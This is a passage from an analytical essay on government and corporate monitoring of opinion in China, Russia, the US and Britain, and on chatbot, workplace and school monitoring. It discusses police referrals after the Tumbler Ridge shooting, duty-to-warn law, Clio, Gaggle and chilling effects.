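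Roberts thinks fear works badly on a whole population, because the state can't punish everyone and people who see an open threat learn that there is something worth knowing. Friction, which makes information harder to reach, works as long as people are impatient. Few will spend ten minutes looking for news they didn't know they were missing.

She compared pairs of bloggers who had written nearly identical posts, one of which censors had deleted and the other they had missed. If deletion had frightened the bloggers who lost a post, they would have avoided the subject afterward, but they didn't. With William Hobbs, she also studied China's sudden block of Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014. The block failed as friction because people noticed it. Many users got a VPN to reach their photos and then found that they could reach other blocked sites too.

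Margaret Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan estimated that the Chinese government floods social media with about 448 million fabricated comments a year. Most praise the country or change the subject, and hardly any argue with critics.

The same three researchers produced a finding that complicates the reversal test. In an experiment published in 2014, they posted 1,200 texts on 100 Chinese websites and watched which ones the censors removed. Posts about protests and other gatherings were much more likely to vanish, whether they supported the government or opposed it. Criticism of officials often survived. Censors who treat both sides alike pass the test, yet they were plainly suppressing politics. What they seemed to fear was people acting together, which is why a definition of monitoring aimed at opinion has to include discussion as well as dissent. (The tolerance for criticism has probably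 shrunk since, given how much of it Citizen Lab found on WeChat's list in 2020.)

Roberts argues that the Chinese state still uses fear but reserves it for journalists, activists and people with large followings. Since 2013, people have risked up to three years in prison for a post that courts judge false and defamatory if 5,000 people view it or 500 share it, so the danger grows with the audience. Orwell's Oceania divides its people in much the same way, watching Party members closely and giving the proles cheap novels, songs and a lottery. The China Roberts describes is therefore closer to the novel than her emphasis on distraction suggests.

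Language models could change the balance by making it easy to identify every critic, however obscure. But they would not remove her other objection to using fear, which is that threats draw people's attention to what the state wants them to ignore.

### Russia

Russia relies more openly on punishment. In February 2023 its internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, launched Oculus to search pictures and videos for banned material, including calls to join unauthorised protests and what Russian law calls LGBT propaganda. According to research that Hussain summarises, the authorities also use it to monitor people who share restricted content. Roskomnadzor said Oculus could process 200,000 images a day, a tiny fraction of what Russians post.

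Automated scanning can deter people without catching everything if the penalties are frightening enough. A Russian law of March 2022 allows up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army, which in practice includes accounts of the war in Ukraine that contradict the government's. Another, in force since September 2025, is among the closest anywhere to Orwell's thoughtcrime. It allows fines for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of "extremist" content, even for people who post nothing.

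### Visas and opinions in the United States

The United States has no law against disloyal opinions, and its constitution would not permit one. But since 2019 it has required nearly all visa applicants to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years.

Supporters of checking the social media of people seeking entry argue that a government may choose whom it admits, and that someone who praises terrorist attacks online may be dangerous. Politicians pressed for such checks after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The wife had entered the country on a fiancée visa. The couple had discussed jihad in private messages, which a check of public posts would have missed. In 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found that the department had tested social media screening without deciding how to measure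 whether it worked.

The checks have grown quickly since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the government has announced these changes itself. That June, after a trial on people travelling to Harvard, the State Department made the checks mandatory for everyone applying for a student or exchange visa. It also told applicants to make their accounts public. In December it added skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles green cards and work permits, said in 2025 that it would count antisemitic activity and "anti-American" views against applicants.

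The government's use of AI is much less clear. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing senior State Department officials, reported in March that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme of AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. Schneier (2025), in *The Trump Administration's Increased Use of Social Media Surveillance*, quoted a Brookings report that Rubio said at least 300 visas had already been revoked. The digital-rights group EFF acknowledges that the full scope remains unclear, and the government has published no figures on how often the software is wrong. A State Department spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the country has "zero tolerance for aliens who support terrorists".

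### AAUP v. Rubio

The best evidence of how officials chose their targets comes from a trial in Boston. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued Rubio and other officials in March 2025 over the arrest of foreign students and academics who had supported the Palestinians. Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses. *Memorandum of Decision* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a related case, sets out his main findings.

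DHS gave a "Tiger Team" of analysts about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a private website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of them and sent the reports to senior officials. The grounds for the arrests that followed included protest attendance, social media posts and newspaper opinion pieces. Officials repeatedly acknowledged that none of the reports on the arrested students relied on violence or material support for terrorists.

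Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), received no definition of "supporting terrorist organisations" from his superiors. John Armstrong, who drafted recommendations for Rubio, never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism, and thought there was "a common understanding in our culture" of it. The Party in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* also leaves its rules unwritten.

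Young ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by deliberately targeting one set of views to frighten people who held them. The policy therefore failed the reversal test. He hardly mentions AI. A private website supplied most of the names and analysts did the reading, so a government can evidently target opinion with ordinary tools. With a language model, the same team could have written 5,000 reports instead of 250.

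In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. To protect members of the two associations, he also gave them a quick way to challenge any change in their immigration status, but an appeals court suspended that part. Both sides have filed their written arguments on appeal and are waiting for a hearing date, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page kept by the Knight Institute, which brought the case.

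Judge Noël Wise went further that August, in a case brought by Stanford University's student newspaper. She held that the laws Rubio had used to cancel visas and deport people are unconstitutional when officials apply them to protected speech. The government's lawyers did not dispute Young's findings of fact. JNS's *Stanford student paper wins ruling against Trump administration's speech-based deportation policy* quotes her account of how the targets had expanded from critics of Israel in March 2025 to critics of the murdered activist Charlie Kirk that September, which is an example of function creep.

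The government still has serious arguments. Congress gave the secretary of state power to deport foreigners whose presence could harm foreign policy. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that people in the country unlawfully generally can't resist deportation by arguing that officials singled them out for their politics. Someone whose visa Rubio has cancelled may fall into that group, so the cancellation itself could remove her best defence against deportation. And in January 2026 an appeals court ruled that Mahmoud Khalil, a protest leader at Columbia University, had to take his objections first through the immigration courts, whose judges work for the Justice Department.

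### The wider programme, still unproved

UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate lawsuit, challenges the monitoring itself. The three labour unions allege that DHS and the State Department use AI to watch the online speech of every visa holder in the country, and that union members have deleted posts and avoided protests as a result. The unions also say the available systems have the capacity to process the accounts of all 55 million US visa holders. The complaint cites the Axios article for the AI reviews in "Catch and Revoke", so it does not independently confirm the article.

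Clayton and Jude (2026), writing for the government in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, replied that the unions had combined assorted statements and actions and called them a programme. They cited a State Department cable telling consular officers that they may not revoke a visa on mere suspicion. They also argued that the 12,502 social media checks USCIS completed in the 2025 financial year were far from mass surveillance, though that figure leaves out the State Department and the rest of DHS.

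Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused on 1 October 2026 to dismiss the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. He decided only that the unions may sue, and no court has yet ruled on whether the programme exists as they describe it.

DHS has bought the tools for a surveillance program. The unions' complaint cites press reports and contracts covering software from Palantir, Babel Street, Penlink and Fivecast, which claims its product can detect "sentiment and emotion" in posts. ICE wrote in a purchasing document that Penlink's product allowed analysis that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* cites a Wall Street Journal estimate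 that DHS spent a record $425 million on surveillance technology in a year. Most of that technology is for finding and tracking people rather than analyzing their opinions, and finding people who are in the country illegally is ICE's job.

The same tracker summarises a Journal report from August 2026 that ICE paid contractors millions to identify accounts that threatened it, and subpoenaed social media companies for the names behind them. Reddit objected that its users were engaging in protected speech. Prosecutors have charged nobody in those cases. An agency is entitled to look for people who send its officers death threats, but if it demands the names of people who merely insult it, it is investigating opinions rather than crimes. The absence of charges suggests that at least some of the accounts belonged to critics.

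### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a contract dispute raised the possibility that the US government would use language models to monitor its own citizens. The Pentagon had a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire with no human involved. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

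The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, that such surveillance was illegal anyway, and that a contractor should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

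Both could be telling the truth, because they meant different things by "surveillance". A government lawyer may not consider it surveillance when an agency analyses data it has legally bought. The Atlantic reported that the talks broke down over this kind of bulk data.

The Pentagon was right that a supplier's terms are a poor way to enforce a constitutional limit, because another supplier can always accept what the first one refused. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day, and after public criticism it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Still, a company's refusal may be the only limit where Congress has set none.

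In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably retaliation for its public criticism. She wrote that no law supported the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned the punishment of a company, and neither court decided whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans. Nobody has produced evidence that the Pentagon had such a programme ready.

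### Britain's disinformation unit

In 2019 the British government set up the Counter Disinformation Unit to track false stories online, and in 2023 renamed it the National Security Online Information Team. The unit is part of the technology department and has no power to arrest anyone or order a post's removal. Ministers say it studies themes in public posts, concentrates on threats such as foreign interference in elections, and doesn't monitor individuals or political debate. If officials think a post breaks a platform's rules, they can refer it to the company, which decides what to do.

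The campaign group Big Brother Watch disputed this in its 2023 report *Ministry of Truth*. It had helped people request the records that this unit and others in the government held about them. The records showed that during the pandemic officials had logged comments by the Conservative MP David Davis and the journalist Peter Hitchens, both critics of the lockdowns. Even a unit that studies only themes has to read individual posts, so a name in a file doesn't prove that officials were tracking that person. But an MP's doubts about the modelling behind a lockdown are political debate in any ordinary sense.

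More evidence came from the United States in 2025, when the House Judiciary Committee, then under Republican control, published emails that British officials had sent to platforms during the riots of August 2024. The riots followed the murder of three girls in Southport and false claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. Mobs attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers, so the government had good reason to worry about what was spreading. But in the emails officials also raised "concerning narratives" about "two-tier" policing, which is the opinion, possibly mistaken, that the police treat some groups more harshly than others.

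The unit can do little to anybody compared with Chinese censors or American immigration officers. Its critics' best complaint is about secrecy. A person whose post disappears can't know that a civil servant suggested removing it, so, like the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, she can't prove who was responsible.

### Four countries compared

All four governments have monitored political opinions, but they differ in how much the people they monitor can find out. A foreign student in Boston could make officials explain their actions under oath, while a WeChat user in Beijing cannot even confirm that a censor exists.

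| | Target | Legal basis | Consequence for the speaker | Court control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Dissent, talk of protest and news the party wants to contain | Cybersecurity Law and later rules that make platforms liable | Usually a blocked message or closed account; prison for some | Almost none, since the party controls the courts |
| Russia | Opposition to the war, protest calls, "extremist" and LGBT material | Laws on extremism, "false information" and protests | Blocked pages, fines, up to 15 years in prison | Courts impose the penalties and rarely acquit |
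| United States (immigration) | Foreigners' views, above all on Israel; alleged to extend much further | Immigration and Nationality Act and two executive orders of January 2025 | Refused or cancelled visa, detention, deportation | Two trial judges have ruled against the government; one appeal awaits a hearing |
| United Kingdom (disinformation unit) | Public posts that officials consider false and harmful | No statute of its own | Possible removal of the post, if the platform agrees | No prior approval; a court could review its conduct if someone found out and sued |

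## Consent: what chatbot users, employees and pupils can refuse

Governments rarely ask permission before monitoring people, but companies usually do, at least on paper. Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts terms that allow OpenAI to check conversations for misuse, and can close the account if they dislike those terms. Winston Smith never agreed to his telescreen and can't switch it off. A defender of scanning can therefore argue that most private monitoring does not meet the fifth condition of the Orwellian charge, which is that people cannot refuse the monitoring without giving up something they need.

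The argument assumes that people know about the monitoring, agree to it freely and have an alternative. These assumptions hold much better for an adult using a chatbot at home than for an employee on the company's messaging system, and they hardly apply to a 13-year-old with a school laptop.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Classifiers, language models, hash matching and blocklists flag conversations for review. These tools look for patterns as well as single messages, because a question that seems harmless alone may look different after a week of similar ones. Trained employees read the flagged messages in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who rate the risk against set criteria and ask mental health and behavioural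 experts about hard cases. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI tells the police.

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how a character in his novel could smuggle a rifle into a stadium. If the software flags the question, a reviewer he doesn't know will read the conversation, see forty pages of the novel above the question, and probably dismiss the flag. Suppose instead that he has spent a week raging about a former boss and then asks what time the boss usually leaves work. After a reviewer reads that conversation, OpenAI might report him even though he has never mentioned a weapon, because its criteria don't require a user to spell out the target, means and timing.

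OpenAI has treated suicide differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring people at risk of harming themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy. The number of people involved was probably another reason. That October it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, too many for any police force to visit.

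Anthropic has a similar process for Claude. Its 2025 privacy terms let it keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. When a user deletes an ordinary conversation, Anthropic erases it from its systems within 30 days.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced some milder measures on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. The chatbot will also refuse to reconstruct past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Fixation is a state of mind, so OpenAI can now act against a user who has neither planned nor threatened anything. But the penalty is a closed chat or a paused account, and a historian who studies massacres loses only the chatbot's help with that research.

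### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its software had flagged the account after she described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some of them wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided against it because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

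O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, sixteen days after the shooting. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago" and would have reported the account under the new ones. The company had apparently relaxed its threshold before the attack without reviewing cases it had decided under the old one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon then asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the Royal Canadian Mounted Police should see it.

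O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name. A drawback of banning someone without reporting her is that the company stops monitoring a person it is worried about, and nobody else starts monitoring her.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI could potentially have prevented the attack. He may be right, but the police already knew a good deal about the shooter. They had visited her home several times over her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had at some point seized guns there and returned them to their lawful owner. A relative said the police returned the guns only about a month before the shooting. A report from OpenAI might have made the police think harder about returning them, although people still dispute whether she used any of those guns.

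US prosecutors say that from November 2025 until the day of the attack, she discussed preparations for it on Discord, a chat service. They have charged the man she allegedly wrote to with conspiracy. Those messages would probably have met even OpenAI's old threshold, but they were on another company's servers.

### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests, the total for any earlier quarter or the number of users. The company promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but did not commit to publishing any of these figures.

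OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. With that many users, 200 referrals a quarter would be one for every four million, which is hardly mass policing. But the number of conversations employees read to find those 200 matters more for privacy, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

OpenAI reports people more often than governments ask it for users' conversations. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests, up from 75 and 10 in the previous six months. OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Its referrals for violence are very rare by comparison.

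OpenAI said its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news stories about two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Brazil held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so he can't be one of the 200 people OpenAI reported in the third quarter.

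His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The complaint deserves an answer, because a user who types "and then what?" may be developing a plan or following a story that the chatbot suggested, and his messages alone don't show which.

Anthropic reports people too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and Anthropic told the local police, who arrested her. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

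She faces a charge of making a written threat, a serious felony. Florida's law covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A threat in a diary kept in a drawer would not count. If typing one to Claude does, it is probably because Anthropic's employees can read the chats. In that case, the monitoring helped make her message a crime as well as providing the evidence. Few people would want Anthropic to ignore a message like hers, but the police can visit someone and assess the danger without prosecutors treating something like a diary entry as a threat she sent.

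### Should AI companies have a duty to warn?

Therapists have faced this problem for decades. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists who realise, or should realise, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

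Canada's Supreme Court set out a similar exception to confidentiality in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), for cases where there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the likely harm is death or serious injury, and the danger is imminent. OpenAI's threshold resembles this test, but no law requires the company to use it.

Giansante thinks a law should set companies' reporting standards. Banks must report transactions that suggest money laundering, and health professionals must act when a patient seems dangerous, because in such matters "no institution should be trusted to set its own reporting standards". She argues that companies will tend to stay silent if they suffer no consequences for it.

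American banks risk heavy fines for missing a suspicious transaction and almost nothing for reporting an innocent one, and in 2023 they filed about 4.6 million reports, far more than investigators could follow up. An AI company has neither a bank's clear records nor the acquaintance of a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask what he meant. Many of its users are also writing thrillers, so an alarming message may be fiction.

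The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that making companies answerable for reporting private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage them to watch people more closely. He told BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them. (Google already does this for child sexual abuse material, but Geist was talking about messages that are disturbing and legal.)

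A duty to warn may also backfire. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they imposed this duty on therapists, and estimated that it raised homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggested that patients stopped confiding violent thoughts and that therapists avoided dangerous patients. It is hard to know how far this applies to chatbots. A therapist can treat someone or have him admitted to hospital, whereas a chatbot might calm him down or, as the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge allege, might help him plan violence.

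*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) proposes a compromise modelled on the American rules for child abuse material. Companies would send serious threats to a tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. These experts might well judge better than a company with a reputation to protect. They would also reduce the risk, which OpenAI has raised, of police visiting the home of someone who has broken no law.

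Van Dort would require companies to report what their algorithms flag. If those algorithms wrongly flagged one user in 10,000, a service with 800 million users would send the tipline 80,000 mistaken reports each quarter, and each would expose a private conversation to more strangers. The rules on child-abuse images work better because a known image is illegal whatever the sender meant, whereas a threat depends on the writer's intent, which is much harder to tell from the text.

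A narrower duty, to report users only when a company's own reviewers have concluded that they are likely to kill someone, would avoid most of these problems. The case for letting a company stay silent about such users is very weak, and OpenAI says it already reports them. This duty would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, because OpenAI's reviewers had not reached that conclusion. To catch cases like that one, companies would have to report people on weaker evidence, and most of those people would never have hurt anyone.

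### What the law now demands

American law generally forbids technology companies from handing over private conversations without a judge's permission. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), the law makes exceptions for child-exploitation images and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Van Dort notes that the emergency exception allows a company to report but does not require it to. In the EU, by contrast, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is less clear whether a private chat with a chatbot counts as hosting.

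Canada has no such duty yet. Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would require chatbot companies to "act responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). In September, after media reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code.

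Canadian officials acted without waiting for a law. Geist recounts that the justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes itself. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) reports that in March Solomon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed bringing Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts into the company's reviews. OpenAI still chooses whom to report, but now does so under government pressure.

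Lawsuits may add more pressure than the ministers have. Victims' families have filed more than thirty against OpenAI since April 2026. British Columbia sued in federal court in California in September, alleging that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, overruled the safety team's recommendation to contact the police. If OpenAI loses, every AI company will learn that failing to report a user can be very expensive. Reporting an innocent person will still carry less legal risk, because the law protects companies that disclose messages in good faith. The problem could then shift from companies reporting too little, which worries Giansante, to reporting too much, which worries Geist.

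The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* warns that putting police reports first raises constitutional and privacy concerns. It recommends starting with risk assessments, published safety plans and an independent regulator. This approach has considerable merit. A chatbot that refuses to help plan a shooting protects people without anyone reading the conversation, although it can't stop a user who has already learned what she needs.

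### Did chatbot users agree to this?

Chatbot users consent to monitoring by clicking a button to accept the terms of service. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people know what they are agreeing to by inviting 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms said that it would share their data with the NSA and their employers, and that they would hand over their first-born child as payment. Three-quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent failed to notice those clauses.

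The terms of real chatbots are more reasonable, but there is no sign that people read them more carefully. The woman in Florida apparently didn't know that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. OpenAI's policies had long allowed it to share data with the authorities, but it didn't describe its police referrals plainly until a blog post in August 2025, two months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, and a chatbot could do the same in its first message.

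Even users who read a chatbot's terms carefully can't know everything they are agreeing to. In May 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations that users had deleted, and the order stood until September. That July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that conversations with an AI should be protected like those with a therapist, but currently had no such protection.

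European companies and regulators put little weight on users' consent, even though adults seem to give it freely, in that nobody makes them use ChatGPT at home. In its European privacy policy, OpenAI justifies its checks for misuse by its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require the user's agreement. This is probably more honest than treating everyone as having read the terms.

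The best part of the consent argument is that chatbot users can go elsewhere. Proton, a Swiss company, offers a chatbot whose stored conversations it says it cannot read. Anyone with a good enough computer can download a model and run it at home, where no company sees the conversation. These alternatives are less capable or less convenient than the leading chatbots, but a person can live without the best chatbot much more easily than without email. (Large businesses have a better option, since AI companies will often agree not to store their data at all.)

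Teenagers have less choice. OpenAI uses software to guess which users are under 18 and puts them under stricter rules. An adult mistaken for a teenager must give more information to another company, Persona, to confirm his age and lift restrictions he never asked for. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

Monitoring protects people less when it is easy to leave, because people planning an attack have the strongest reason to do so. It will mostly catch those who don't know about it, act on impulse or half want someone to stop them. That may still be very valuable, since many attackers tell someone beforehand. But it is hard to reconcile with the consent argument, because the system works best on people who never understood what they had agreed to.

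### Studying conversations without singling anyone out

AI companies can learn a lot about how people use chatbots without reporting on any individual. Anthropic published one method, Clio, in December 2024. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out names and other private details. Software groups similar descriptions together, and Claude gives each group a title, such as "help with job applications". Clio discards groups with too few users, and Claude then checks the rest for anything that might identify someone. Anthropic's analysts see the groups and their sizes, but not the conversations.

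In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Anthropic also ran it on a million real conversations and found that over a tenth were about building websites and apps.

Clio meets the second condition, reading of content, because a language model still reads everything. It is nearly harmless by Stanley's test, which is whether anything happens to the person as a result. For the same reason, it can't replace the kind of monitoring that flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Clio discards small groups, and that would include one person describing a school shooting.

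The anonymity also depends on Anthropic's rules. Clio once revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had looked suspicious. Anthropic removed the accounts, which required tracing the pattern back to them. A government could ask it to trace the accounts in a group called "people planning a protest" in the same way.

### Messages at work

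Employers can scan messages in Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar programs for harassment, leaked secrets or signs of fraud. In 2024 CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks were among the clients of Aware, whose software analyses such messages. Aware said it held data on 20 billion interactions by more than 3 million employees. One of its tools could show a client how staff of a certain age or in a certain region were reacting to a new company policy. Aware's chief executive said this tool did not name individuals, but that a separate one could for extreme threats and other risks the client had chosen in advance.

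An employer that measures what its staff think of a new policy is monitoring opinion, even if it sees only averages. Wanting to know whether a policy is unpopular is a respectable reason, and a survey would serve the same purpose. But unlike a survey, this monitoring doesn't let staff decline to answer.

Employees usually know in general terms that their employer can read their work messages. They are much less free to refuse than chatbot users are, because most people need their job more than they need a chatbot. European data protection authorities therefore rarely accept an employee's consent as valid, and an employer has to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had sacked an engineer after recording his private messages to his brother and his fiancée on an account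 meant for work. He knew that the company banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not checked whether it had told him how closely it would monitor him. The judges wrote that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and workers cannot waive the ban. A call centre, for example, may not use software to judge from its agents' voices whether they are angry. However, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. On that interpretation, the ban doesn't cover software that infers from an employee's messages that he is bitter about his manager, although the messages probably reveal more than his face does.

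In some industries, employees can't refuse monitoring because the state requires it. American financial regulators require brokers to supervise their staff's business messages because these can contain evidence of fraud and insider trading. When bankers moved their conversations to WhatsApp and personal phones, regulators fined their firms more than $2 billion. The rule has a good purpose and covers only business messages, but it means bankers can't lawfully discuss a deal in messages that nobody can check.

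### Pupils and Gaggle

Pupils have the least choice about being monitored. Gaggle, an American company that works with about 1,500 school districts, scans the email, documents and pictures in pupils' school accounts for signs of suicide, violence, drugs and sexual content. Gaggle's staff review what the software flags and alert the school, or the police if they can't reach anyone there in an emergency.

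The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the monitoring software Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nothing to worry about, including over 200 from homework. One former pupil said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health". Pupils in a photography class had to explain pictures that the software had mistaken for nudity and deleted.

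Two false alarms for every real problem is an acceptable rate if the real problem is a suicidal child and a false alarm leads to a short talk with a counsellor. The same rate is much worse when schools treat flags as offences. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged her joke about killing Mexicans, and she spent the night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment".

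Evidence of benefit is limited. School staff and others interviewed by RAND Corporation researchers for a 2023 report described pupils at immediate risk of suicide whom nobody would have identified without the software. The researchers found hardly any studies that measured how accurate it was or how often it helped. Gaggle has claimed to save more than a thousand lives in one school year, but it counts serious alerts and can't know how many of the children involved would otherwise have died.

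In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Some of these examinations may have saved lives and others may have frightened children who needed gentler help, but nobody can know how many did either without following up with the children.

Monitoring for children's safety can also endanger their privacy in ways largely unrelated to the scan. When reporters from The Seattle Times and the AP asked for records about the monitoring software used in Vancouver, Washington, the school district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. Pupils had written about depression, abuse and their sexuality.

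Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, arguing that its scanning violated their rights to free speech and to freedom from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court has held since *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) that schools can search a pupil without a warrant but normally need reasonable grounds for suspicion, and Gaggle searches everyone's files without such grounds. The district's most useful precedent is probably *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995), in which the court allowed random drug tests for school athletes. But one of the court's reasons was that athletes choose to join a team and accept its rules, whereas the law requires children to go to school.

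Student journalists in Lawrence, Kansas, persuaded their district to exempt their files in 2024, after objecting that the monitoring software Gaggle could expose their sources. They succeeded because they were organised and could appeal to a state law protecting the student press, advantages that most pupils lack. A school can answer that it owns the accounts and that pupils may keep private writing on their own devices. That is reasonable advice for a child with a laptop at home, but a child whose only computer belongs to the school has to either write where Gaggle can read it or not write on a computer at all.

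## Chilling effects: does monitoring make people censor themselves?

Self-censorship, the sixth condition of the Orwellian charge, concerns only lawful speech. It includes a pupil keeping her depression out of an essay because Gaggle might flag it, but not a pupil deciding against emailing a classmate a threat for the same reason, which is what the school hoped for.

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this distinction in 1978. He described a chilling effect as a kind of deterrence and pointed out that lawmakers want to deter some things. Deterrence becomes a problem when it also stops people from doing things the law allows, because they can't tell exactly what it forbids or fear that a court will get it wrong. A father who has read about Mark, whom Google reported over pictures he took for a doctor, might refuse to take such pictures himself, even though they are legal and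 the doctor may need them.

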